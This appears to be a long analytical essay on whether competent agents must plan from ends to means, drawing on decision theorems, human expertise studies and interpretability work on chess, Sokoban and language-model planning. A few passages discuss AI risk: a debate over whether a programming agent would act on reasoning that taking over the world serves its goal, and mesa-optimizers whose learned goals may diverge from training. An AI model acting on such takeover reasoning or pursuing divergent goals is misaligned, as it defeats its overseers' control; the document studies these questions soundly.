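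Cifuentes also found a way to extract the probabilities with simpler goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences. For agents that do not randomise, the error then falls faster, roughly as (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. With the sticky door, the outsider might ask whether the robot would rather try for one success or for three failures in a row. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, so a perfect robot prefers them to one success, which has a probability of 0.3. It prefers one success to four failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.24. These two answers place the probability of success between about 0.28 and 0.32.

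When extended to hidden states, the theorem still applies to an agent to which all states look the same, so a nearly blind agent would seem to know its world. Cifuentes explains that an optimal agent can pursue these goals by moving at random after its first action, and the only reasoning it needs is the calculation behind that action. Without a deadline, it will eventually return to the right state and take the required action. It can even achieve a goal without finding out, because the goals refer to the hidden states and not to what the agent observes.

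He notes that the result fails for goals about observations, because an agent that sees nothing can pursue such goals optimally without knowing anything about the underlying world. It may also fail if the agent is penalized for taking longer. Most real tasks involve such a penalty, and whether a similar theorem holds for them is still open.

### Knowledge without search

Under their conditions, the theorems support premise 2 in a weak sense. An agent that does well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain information about what its actions lead to. This rules out one counterexample to the premise, a system that regularly succeeds on the first attempt without such information. The information could have got there in any way, including by a developer putting it in by hand, like the dispatcher's card in the van.

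Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that it uses the model to plan. Even a lookup table listing the best action for every goal and history would meet the conditions of their theorem, and an outsider could recover the door's 0.3 from the actions it lists.

No real system could store such a table, and transition probabilities are an obvious compact substitute, but a system can use them without searching. To choose the right light, the robot only has to compare k with 0.3 times the number of pushes, which it can do without imagining any pushes. The goals in the proof are deep only because they repeat the same small task many times, so an agent can do well at them without the kind of planning the maintenance robot needs to weigh a repair against a walk to the engineer. To show that a real network searches, we need evidence about its internal workings.

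The 2025 theorem also does not address premise 4, the claim that the goal belongs to the system. The agent receives its goal as an input, and the proof requires that the outsider can change that goal from one question to the next. The sticky-door robot must aim for few successes as readily as for many. An agent that cared about getting through the door regardless of its instructions would show red even at k = 4, and so fail the theorem's test of competence.

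## Do human experts handle unfamiliar situations by searching from ends to means?

The theorems don't settle premise 3's claim that competence in novel domains requires search. People are a good test case, because they cope with a wider range of situations than any other known system and can say afterwards what they were thinking. Psychologists have studied the thinking of chess players, fire chiefs and other experts since the 1940s. Much of what they found looks more like recognition than a search from ends to means.

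### Problem-solving as search

The main account in favour of search comes from Newell and Simon, two of the creators of the General Problem Solver. *Human Problem Solving* sets out their theory as it stood in 1970. They had asked people to solve puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign digits to the other nine letters. Trying them all at five a minute would take weeks, but many people solve the puzzle within ten minutes.

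Experts solve the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5, by working on the column with the fewest unknowns. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 gives T = 0 and carries 1, and each new digit makes another column easier. This settles six of the nine remaining letters without guessing.

Simon and Newell called one common method means-ends analysis. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for an action that would reduce it. If the courier has to deliver a parcel to an island, the first difference is distance, so she drives towards it. At the coast the remaining difference is water, so she looks for a ferry. By 1970 Simon and Newell saw this method as a special case of selective search, which uses any available information to decide where to look next. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, still treated means-ends problem-solving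 as the general structure of human cognition, though he added a notion of strength to explain why people improve with practice.

People don't search much, however. Simon and Newell estimated that a person thinking aloud gets through about ten states of a problem per minute. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a pile of discs from one spindle to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With four discs there are only 81 arrangements, yet adults have to work at it. With five there are 243, and most people find the puzzle very difficult. People this slow can succeed in a large field only if something other than search has already ruled out nearly all the options.

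Simon and Newell also left a gap that matters for novel domains. Their theory explained how people search once they have represented a problem in a certain way, but not how they arrive at the representation. Suppose 109 players enter a knockout tennis tournament, and the organisers want the draw with the fewest matches. Nobody could search through all the possible draws. But each match eliminates one player, so every draw takes exactly 108 matches, and anyone who notices this doesn't need to search. Simon and Newell had only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers to how people find a representation for a new task, and finding one may be the hardest part of solving a problem in an unfamiliar field.

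### What chess masters see

The best chess players don't seem to win by considering more moves than weaker players. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein describe Adriaan de Groot's finding from the 1940s that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. In 1973 William Chase and Simon estimated that a master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. Simon later defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

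Grandmasters do look ahead, though. De Groot's players followed one line of moves until they reached a position they could judge, then went back to the start and explored another line. He called this progressive deepening. Simon and Newell thought players search this way because they cannot hold many positions in memory, and pointed out that a computer with more memory could search more efficiently. Players recognize which few lines deserve attention and check them with a narrow search.

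This modestly supports premise 3, but chess is a poor test of novelty. Kahneman and Klein count it among the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge. The master learned every pattern from the same game with the same rules.

### The fire commanders

Fires vary more than chess games and leave less time to think. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American fire officers. The officers had 23 years of experience on average, and each described at least one difficult incident he had commanded. The 32 incidents were 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Klein and colleagues identified 156 decision points in these accounts, moments when the officer could have done something else.

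The researchers had expected officers to choose between only two options at a time, because there would be no time for more. But the officers usually did not compare even two, and said they had not made a decision at all. The interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative that a novice might have tried. The table gives the counts, with one unusual fire, at an oil and gas pumping station, in a separate column.

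| How the officer chose | Other incidents | Pumping-station fire | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a typical situation and took the typical action | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) | 127 (81%) |
| Weighed two or more options | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) | 18 (12%) |
| Worked out a new option | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) | 11 (7%) |
| Total | 134 | 22 | 156 |

Outside the pumping station, even the officers who weighed options did so briefly. They considered one or two factors, such as speed or safety, and did not try to think of more options. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned down. He could use what was left of the staircase or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer.

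Klein and colleagues built their recognition-primed decision model on these accounts. An experienced commander recognises a situation as a familiar type, and so knows which goals make sense, which signs to watch for and which action usually works. If he has time, he considers how that action would go. He then carries it out, adjusts it or drops it for the next most typical action. According to Kahneman and Klein, later studies found the same pattern in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

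Klein and colleagues relied on the officers' memories, did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way, and did not measure whether the decisions were right. They offered the model as a hypothesis. But the low count is probably not the result of leading questions, because their first questions invited the officers to describe a deliberate comparison, and the officers firmly declined.

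Time pressure may explain part of it. Officers never weighed options against each other at the 39 decision points where lives were in immediate danger. They did so at 12 of the 56 where the fire merely had some potential to grow, although seven of those 12 came from the pumping station.

### Comparing no options and making no forecast

The commanders may have thought about consequences, because someone who considers only one plan can still forecast where it will lead.

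In one rescue, an unconscious motorist lay in a crashed car whose doors would not open. Other firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutters, the standard tool. The commander noticed that the roof supports had already snapped, and it occurred to him that his crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds imagining the lift, including the angle and how they would support the driver's back. He ran through it at least once more, found no problem and gave the order, and the rescue succeeded.

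In another rescue, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front. She was face down, so he imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a strap, another standard device, for the same reason, and could find no simple way of using it differently. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to attach themselves to ladders, which can be fastened from behind. All this took less than a minute. The belt was too large for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope around her wrists.

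In terms of the formula u(f(s, p)), each commander took one plan, predicted its result f and accepted it if the score u was good enough. Neither looked for the plan with the highest score. This is a thin form of consequentialist cognition. It satisfies premise 2, which requires prediction, but only partly satisfies premise 3, because the commanders never ranked the options.

It is unclear how often commanders do even this much, because the table records how many options an officer considered but not whether he imagined any results. In most of the 127 typical cases, the officers recognised the situation and acted, and reported no conscious evaluation.

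Recognition can also give a person a forecast that he uses to check an action rather than to choose it. At a burning plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. From experience, he expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was hitting the heart of the fire. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. A person can therefore adjust his actions, which Soares treats as the mark of wanting something, by comparing what happens with what usually happens.

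Another officer took his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the centre of the fire. The water had little effect, and the room grew very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", while Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the usual pattern. He did not predict the collapse. He responded to an unfamiliar situation by leaving it, which can itself be a good stored habit.

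### When the patterns run out

The pumping station fire was the only one for which the officers had no patterns. In midwinter, with a wind chill of −40 degrees Fahrenheit, a huge oil tank ruptured and caught fire, and the flames rose more than 50 feet. The site had no water and hardly any foam. Crews arrived from six small towns, and at first nobody was clearly in charge.

The chiefs responded as the argument predicts. They compared options or tried to construct new ones at 12 of the 22 decision points, against 17 of 134 in the other incidents. But they could not tell what each option would lead to, so they spent two days stumbling around and took the third day off to plan. One of them said later that "our heads were like stone". The fire lasted a week. Klein and colleagues attribute the eventual success largely to consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

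When recognition failed, people turned to search, but other people's recognition did most to put out the fire. This evidence comes from two officers' accounts of a single incident, and much of the deliberation took place in groups, where people may compare options aloud to persuade one another. It was also a new task in a familiar field. The chiefs knew a great deal about fire, but their search went poorly because their world model was too weak to give a usable forecast for each option, and more deliberation could not make up for that.

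Kahneman and Klein explain that intuition deserves trust only when a field has regularities that link visible signs to later events, and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses who care for premature babies can often detect a dangerous infection before a blood test does, because the infection has visible signs and the nurses see many babies. Experts on world politics do no better than newspaper readers at long-term forecasts, because the events are too complex for anyone to predict.

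Professionals can be skilled at some tasks in their job and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Financial analysts may judge a firm's commercial prospects well without being able to tell whether its shares are cheap. The tasks in each pair are closely related, and the same person brings the same intelligence to both. This counts against the idea that whatever makes people competent at one task carries over to the next, although some of the tasks may be harder or less predictable than others.

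Experts don't always know when they have crossed such a boundary. Kahneman and Klein found no inner sign that separates a skilled intuition from a bad one, and people can feel certain of either. They do think some experts can notice when a situation breaks the usual pattern. A good physician may realise that a patient fits no familiar diagnosis, and then deliberately search for the right one. If this is how experts usually handle novelty, they also rely on recognition to know when to search, and an expert who doesn't notice that a case is new will confidently apply the wrong habit.

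### Does practice replace search?

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) found that people searched more deeply as they became more skilled at a board game. If skill were only recognition, search should shrink with practice, as it seemed to for the rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets they no longer wanted. In the game, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but there are about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions, so nobody can memorize the right move for each.

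Van Opheusden and colleagues could not observe planning directly, so they fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores a position by its visible features, such as three pieces in a row, and searches ahead along the most promising lines. It also drops some features at random to simulate lapses of attention. On moves not used to fit it, the model predicted the player's choice 41% of the time. It also partly predicted how long people thought and which squares they looked at. The researchers compared it with 22 alternatives, and models without search explained people's choices less well.

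Thirty people then played the game in five sessions. By the model's estimate, they looked about one move further ahead in the last session than in the first. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed about 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players' judgement of which features mattered did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had played at least 100 games, planning depth also grew with practice.

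In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place this result in the long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. Recognising patterns may help players look ahead. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the features that the model uses to judge positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts see these features faster, judge more positions per second and so have time to look further ahead. Practice would then make search faster instead of replacing it.

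More search did not always help. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned further ahead when they had more time but played no better, so their results alone would not have revealed the extra planning. Based on the model, they may also have overlooked more features with 20 seconds, which would have cancelled the benefit.

The depth of search is uncertain. The model's estimate of four to six moves is higher than players report or earlier studies found. A version that stops searching when its choice is unlikely to change gives lower estimates, although depth still rises with skill. The experiment is also better evidence about new tasks than about new fields. The players received simple rules and a fixed goal, and those in the laboratory began with roughly the right idea of which features were valuable. They must have brought that idea from elsewhere,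 perhaps from similar games.

### "Shaped cognition"

In early 2026, commenters drew on research on expertise to debate *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who doubts that capable models must pursue one narrow goal by any means. A commenter who defended him contrasted two programming agents. One asks which actions would make it most likely that the software gets written, and notices that taking over the world is among them. The other has "shaped cognition", meaning that training has taught it to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over the world but doesn't act on it, just as people often admit that an argument is sound and then ignore it.

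The commenter argued that human experts resemble the second agent because, in most established fields, reasoning from consequences leads to mistakes and is typical of novices, while experts immediately see what to do. But the commenter conceded that nobody could have reached the Moon that way, and that each kind of thinking contains some of the other. Someone with shaped habits still reasons about consequences locally, and someone planning from consequences relies on habits to pick out strategies worth considering. The commenter did not think the argument was strong enough to justify building a general AI.

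An opponent replied that people fail for many reasons, so cases where they reason badly from consequences are weak evidence of how powerful such reasoning is. Better evidence would come from fierce competition in which exceptional success is possible and there are no limits on time or resources. The opponent also held that consequentialism is powerful whatever today's AI systems are like, and that if somebody built a capable AI without it, somebody else could probably build a stronger one with it.

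The research supports the defender's description of established fields. This does not seriously weaken the argument, because premise 1 concerns novel domains, where people have had no chance to form the habits. Even for familiar fields, the claim that reasoning from consequences is a sign of a novice is too strong. Players of four-in-a-row looked further ahead as they improved, and some of the most experienced fire commanders imagined a plan before ordering it.

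The reply also has a weakness, because chess is among the most competitive human activities and its champions still depend on an enormous store of patterns as well as on search. The point about time and resources is stronger. Most of the fire commanders' decisions took less than a minute, so they are weak evidence about a project that thousands of engineers plan for years. Nobody has counted the decisions in such a project the way Klein and colleagues counted those at fires.

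Neither commenter's evidence establishes what an AI would care about. A programmer can search hard for the cause of a bug without looking for ways to seize power, so the amount of search a task requires does not determine the scope of the searcher's goals.

### What people borrow from one another

The commander at the overpass worked out his solution in under a minute, but other people had already made the harness, strap and ladder belt and trained him to use them. His search consisted of finding a new use for one piece of this equipment, and he overlooked the rope because, according to Klein and colleagues, firefighters no longer think of ropes as rescue tools. At the pumping station, the consultants provided similar help.

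People can also pass on patterns that nobody has yet put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe how researchers questioned nurses who could detect infections in premature babies but at first couldn't say how. By going through particular cases, the researchers identified a range of signs, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a nurse relying on her knowledge of adults could have been misled. One of the researchers and another colleague confirmed the findings at a second hospital and created a training programme, which taught new nurses what would otherwise have taken them years of practice to learn.

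Inherited knowledge of this kind makes human success weaker evidence that individuals search from ends to means. When a newcomer does well in an unfamiliar ward, someone else may have already done the learning, as the dispatcher did when he left a card in the courier's van. Byrnes could reply that humanity had no teacher, so somebody must have discovered each technique. Somebody did, but discovery need not have involved much forecasting. People can stumble on a technique and keep it because it works, and the nurses learned their signs from many cases before anyone could explain them.

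No study measures how much of human competence in new situations comes from search, transferred patterns or culture. The evidence here suggests that most options and forecasts come from patterns and culture, and that search usually consists of testing one or a few options against a rough idea of what would be good enough. Search becomes more common as situations become less familiar, rising from 13% of decisions in the other incidents to 55% at the pumping station, if we count every decision in which officers weighed or constructed options. This supports premise 3 as a claim that people turn to search when their habits fail. It gives much less support to the idea that search makes them succeed, since the chiefs who searched the most did badly until someone arrived who already knew the answer.

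## Do neural networks plan, or do they rely on learned patterns?

Psychologists had to infer how chess masters and fire commanders think from what these people said and did. With a neural network, researchers can record all the internal activity and alter any part of it while the network runs. This lets them test premise 3 more directly by checking whether a network that performs well compares the predicted results of its actions or relies on patterns from its training. Most of the detailed evidence comes from games and puzzles, because researchers can work out what a good plan would look like in them.

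### Three kinds of evidence

Many game-playing programs combine a neural network with a separate search program. The network judges positions, and the search program uses these judgements to explore many continuations. Researchers can switch off the search program and measure how well the network plays alone. If it still plays well, it doesn't need the separate program, but it may still search internally. A network processes each position in successive layers, and each layer could search a little further ahead.

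Probes, like the ones that reconstructed a maze from a language model's activity, can detect internal look-ahead. If a probe can predict a move that the network will make several turns later, the network's activity contains information about that move. To check that the probe isn't working out the answer by itself, researchers usually train a second probe on something that shouldn't contain the plan, such as an untrained copy of the network.

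Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test this, researchers change the network's activity and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Similarly, if someone redrew a road on the courier's map and she then took a different route, we would know she was using the map.

### Grandmaster chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without a search program. They collected 10 million human games from the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing on a single processor. The largest network learned to predict these estimates, and it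 plays by choosing the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero solved with search (95.6%). Memorized positions cannot explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data.

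The network did worse against other programs. The table gives some of the ratings from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues held. These ratings are not comparable with the 2895. For AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor, the first column shows the stronger of each program's two networks.

| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
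| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | not applicable |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | not applicable | 2935 |

Search adds 440 points to Leela's rating. By the usual Elo formula, Leela with search would score about 93% against its own network playing without search. More recent networks are stronger. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Leela's BT4 network reaches grandmaster level without search and won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100. The best programs still use search.

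The transformer also had trouble finishing games. In a winning position, several moves often tied for the top score, and the network had no record of which winning plan it had begun, so it sometimes switched between plans and drew or even lost. In such positions, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top-scoring moves, so the rating of 2895 includes a little help from search.

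These results show that strong play does not require running a search program when choosing a move. But the network learned from Stockfish, which had done an enormous amount of searching beforehand. The network also compares all its legal moves by their predicted chance of winning, so it ranks actions by how well they serve a goal, though each prediction is only a number and need not include any future moves.

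### Signs of look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of future moves in one of Leela's networks, which plays above 2600 on Lichess without search. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether the activity for a square involved in a later move affected the choice of the current one.

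They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activity on h4 should matter, although no piece will go there until two moves later. (Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move.)

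For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one. Then they ran the strong network on the original board while replacing its activity on a single square with activity from the altered board. When they did this in the tenth layer at the square of the third move, the correct move became less likely, with an average effect equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, the effect at even the most sensitive one was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

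The researchers also found a part of the network that passes information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. The network computes about 1.5 million numbers of this kind for each position. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting just one of them to zero in this part reduced the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a fall in its probability from 50% to 18%. A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

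Jenner and colleagues note that the transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues has a similar design and strength, so it may look ahead internally too. The effect of depth fits this idea. Among small versions with the same number of parameters, those with 4 layers solved 40.5% of puzzles and those with 16 layers solved 81.3%. More layers allow more steps of look-ahead, but they could also help a network recognise more complicated patterns.

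A search compares several lines of play rather than following just one, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network does this. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that it considers several sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The extent of this look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

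*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether the network's look-ahead had failed or been overridden. The paper concludes that learned habits can override look-ahead. A network may therefore contain a search procedure without always relying on it, so evidence of planning in one position doesn't show how the network chooses in another.

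### Planning without a teacher

Chess networks usually learn from the results of a search performed outside the network. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained networks without that help to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers rewarded the networks for progress and supplied no model of the game or planning procedure, but their best network repeats its computation several times before each move.

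After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 92% for a simpler network and 84% for an agent built to simulate the future. Making the best network stand still for up to ten steps before it could act improved its results on harder levels by about 5%. Guez and colleagues regarded this benefit from extra computing time as a sign of planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide what it does, which is close to premise 3. To test whether a network of the same type plans in this sense, they examined it and then tried to change its plans.

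#### Changing a plan, step by step

The network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers would indicate whether the agent was going to step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never.

They ran the agent on 3,000 levels, recorded the 32 numbers for each square, and labelled each square according to what the agent went on to do. Then they trained probes to predict the labels. For each of the five possible labels, a probe multiplies each of the square's 32 numbers by a weight and adds up the products. It then picks the label with the highest total. On 1,000 new levels, these probes did far better than probes that were given only the board.

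The researchers can also use the weights to write an answer into the network. If they add the weights for "never" to a square's numbers, the rest of the network should treat that square as one the agent will not step on again.

For the test, the researchers designed 25 levels in which all the boxes and targets lay in one area, reachable by a short path or a long path, then rotated and mirrored the levels to make 200. Without intervention, the agent takes the short path. The researchers added the "never" weights to squares on the short path at every step, and wrote the direction of the long path into the long path's first square until the agent stepped there. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long path.

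When they changed the third layer, this happened in 98.8% of levels. Random weights of a similar size succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, so merely disturbing the squares can sometimes divert the agent. The success rate varied greatly between sets of random weights. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make the agent push a box to its target by a longer route. They succeeded in 80.6% of levels, against 4.1% with random weights.

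#### How the network builds its plan

The experiment shows that the plan guides the agent, but most of the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans came from examples, such as one where it replaced a blocked route with a longer one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network starts short pieces of path at the boxes and at the targets, and extends them towards each other with each pass of its computation. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two directions compete at the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

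The network stores these paths in 59 of its 96 grids of internal numbers. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped those grids from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by only 10.5%. Four other networks, trained separately, had similar mechanisms.

This satisfies premise 3 fairly well. The network represents future actions, rejects those that lead to obstacles and chooses between alternatives. But it does not list complete plans and score each one, so a researcher looking only for a conventional search procedure would have missed these steps.

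### Does planning appear where patterns would do?

Researchers often choose tasks where planning should be useful. Jenner and colleagues removed every chess puzzle that a weaker network could solve, and a single push in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable. Results from such tasks are poor evidence that networks plan in easy situations. Cruz's finding that look-ahead depends on the position suggests that networks plan selectively.

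Training can also change which problems benefit from extra planning time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measured how much eight extra thinking steps improved an agent's results as it learned. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. The agent may have learned patterns that made planning unnecessary on medium levels, or it may have learned to plan fast enough to finish without the extra steps.

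In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much search contributes to the performance of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its environment and searches ahead in it. They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, Go on a small board and the control of simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0% and the full program got 100%.

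| How the program used search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Looked only one step ahead to compute what to learn | 46.7% |
| Searched deeply to compute what to learn | 68.5% |
| Searched to choose its moves during training | 66.7% |
| Searched for both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| Searched for both purposes, and also when playing after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. Afterwards the network could usually do nearly as well without search, except in Go and a task that involves swinging a simulated pendulum upright. Deep search was often unnecessary even during training, and looking two steps ahead worked reasonably well in Sokoban and Go.

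Search can therefore produce competence that no longer depends on searching, at least when later use resembles training. Similarly, the rats formed habits after hundreds of rewards. Success is also weaker evidence that a system searches, because the search may have ended before anyone tested the system.

### Does it help most in unfamiliar positions?

Premise 1 concerns situations that training supplied no responses for, so unfamiliar positions are the more important test. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man, then tested them on a different kind of maze. Searching with the learned model raised their scores only slightly, and too much search lowered them a lot because errors in the model accumulated.

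When the researchers replaced the learned model with the game's own simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But the scores levelled off far below what an agent could have reached by training on the new mazes.

One reason is that a planner needs a good ranking of outcomes as well as good forecasts. In another test, the agents tried moves evenly instead of concentrating on those their training favoured, and their performance collapsed even when they planned with the game's own simulator. Hamrick and colleagues think the network's estimates of value were unreliable for moves it would rarely have made. In Sokoban, the agent would have done much better by choosing the move its training favoured, without planning. Unlike the chiefs at the pumping station, who had poor forecasts, these agents had excellent forecasts but a poor sense of which results were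 good.

Other results are more favourable to planning. Guez and colleagues' best network, trained on levels with four boxes, lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven. A smaller version that did less computation per move lost 18.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they strengthened the connections that extend its paths. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proved that a transformer can learn a search procedure when its only reward comes at the end of the task. The procedure carries over from shallow trees of options to deep ones.

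In these successes the problem became larger but its rules stayed the same, so the old search procedure and standard of success still applied. A new field might require changing both. Planning seems to help most when a position is difficult but its elements are familiar. It is less useful when the planner cannot judge outcomes reliably, which is more likely in a new field than in a larger Sokoban level.

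Chess networks without a search program can also handle some unfamiliar positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) credits such a network with compositionality, the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways. This ability could come from internal search or from learned patterns that combine well, and success alone doesn't show which.

### Rhymes in language models

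Language models have no board on which to look for future moves, so researchers have often used rhyme instead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could complete a rhyming couplet. It could improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" already active before the model began the second line.

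Planning involves both choosing a last word in advance and writing words that lead to it, which *What's the plan?* (2026) calls forward and backward planning, respectively. For example, a model that is going to answer "elephant" should write "an" before it, not "a". The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, through mechanisms that resemble those in Haiku.

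*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only the forward part of planning when Qwen-3 models wrote couplets. The researchers altered the models' internal activity to favour a different rhyme, and the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changed the last word to match. To test whether the earlier words also prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers took the unfinished lines written under this influence and let the models complete them without it. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the middle of the line had apparently not adapted to the new ending. That figure is somewhat too high because the test included only cases in which the models had rhymed successfully at first.

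Studies can disagree about how many models plan simply because they set different standards. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between activity that a probe can use to predict the rhyme and activity that causes it. To test for causation, researchers insert activity from a text with a different rhyme and check whether the model switches to that rhyme. Counting every model whose activity predicts its rhymes would overstate the number that plan.

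Even a model that meets the stricter standard may not satisfy premise 3. Two candidate words were active in Haiku, which suggests that it considered alternatives but doesn't show that it compared the lines they would lead to. Rhyming couplets are also common in the text that models learn from, so the example shows planning only in a familiar domain.

Some language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and may search in the text itself. Results in chess suggest that this isn't always the stronger method. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports no known case of a language model reaching competition-level chess by reasoning in words, although Ruoss and colleagues' network had reached grandmaster level without such reasoning.

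### Can researchers separate the end from the plan?

If an AI stores its plans and goals separately, developers might be able to replace the goals and keep the ability to plan. The Sokoban agent's goal is only partly built in. Each level supplies the positions of the targets, while the connections that start a path at each target encode the rule that boxes belong there. When Bush and colleagues rewrote the agent's route, it still pushed every box onto a target, so they had changed its plan without changing its goal. They did not try to change the goal without changing the plan.

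Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their network a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, where that goal may differ from the one it was trained on. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, which should make it prefer short routes. But the values the network assigns to paths do not depend on their length. It usually chooses short paths only because the pieces growing from the box and the target meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

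Whether the network's goal differs from the one it was trained for depends on where one looks. The stored values show no preference for short routes, but the whole process usually selects them, as it was trained to do. The same numbers represent both the path and how strongly the network favours it, so there is no separate list of preferences to remove or edit.

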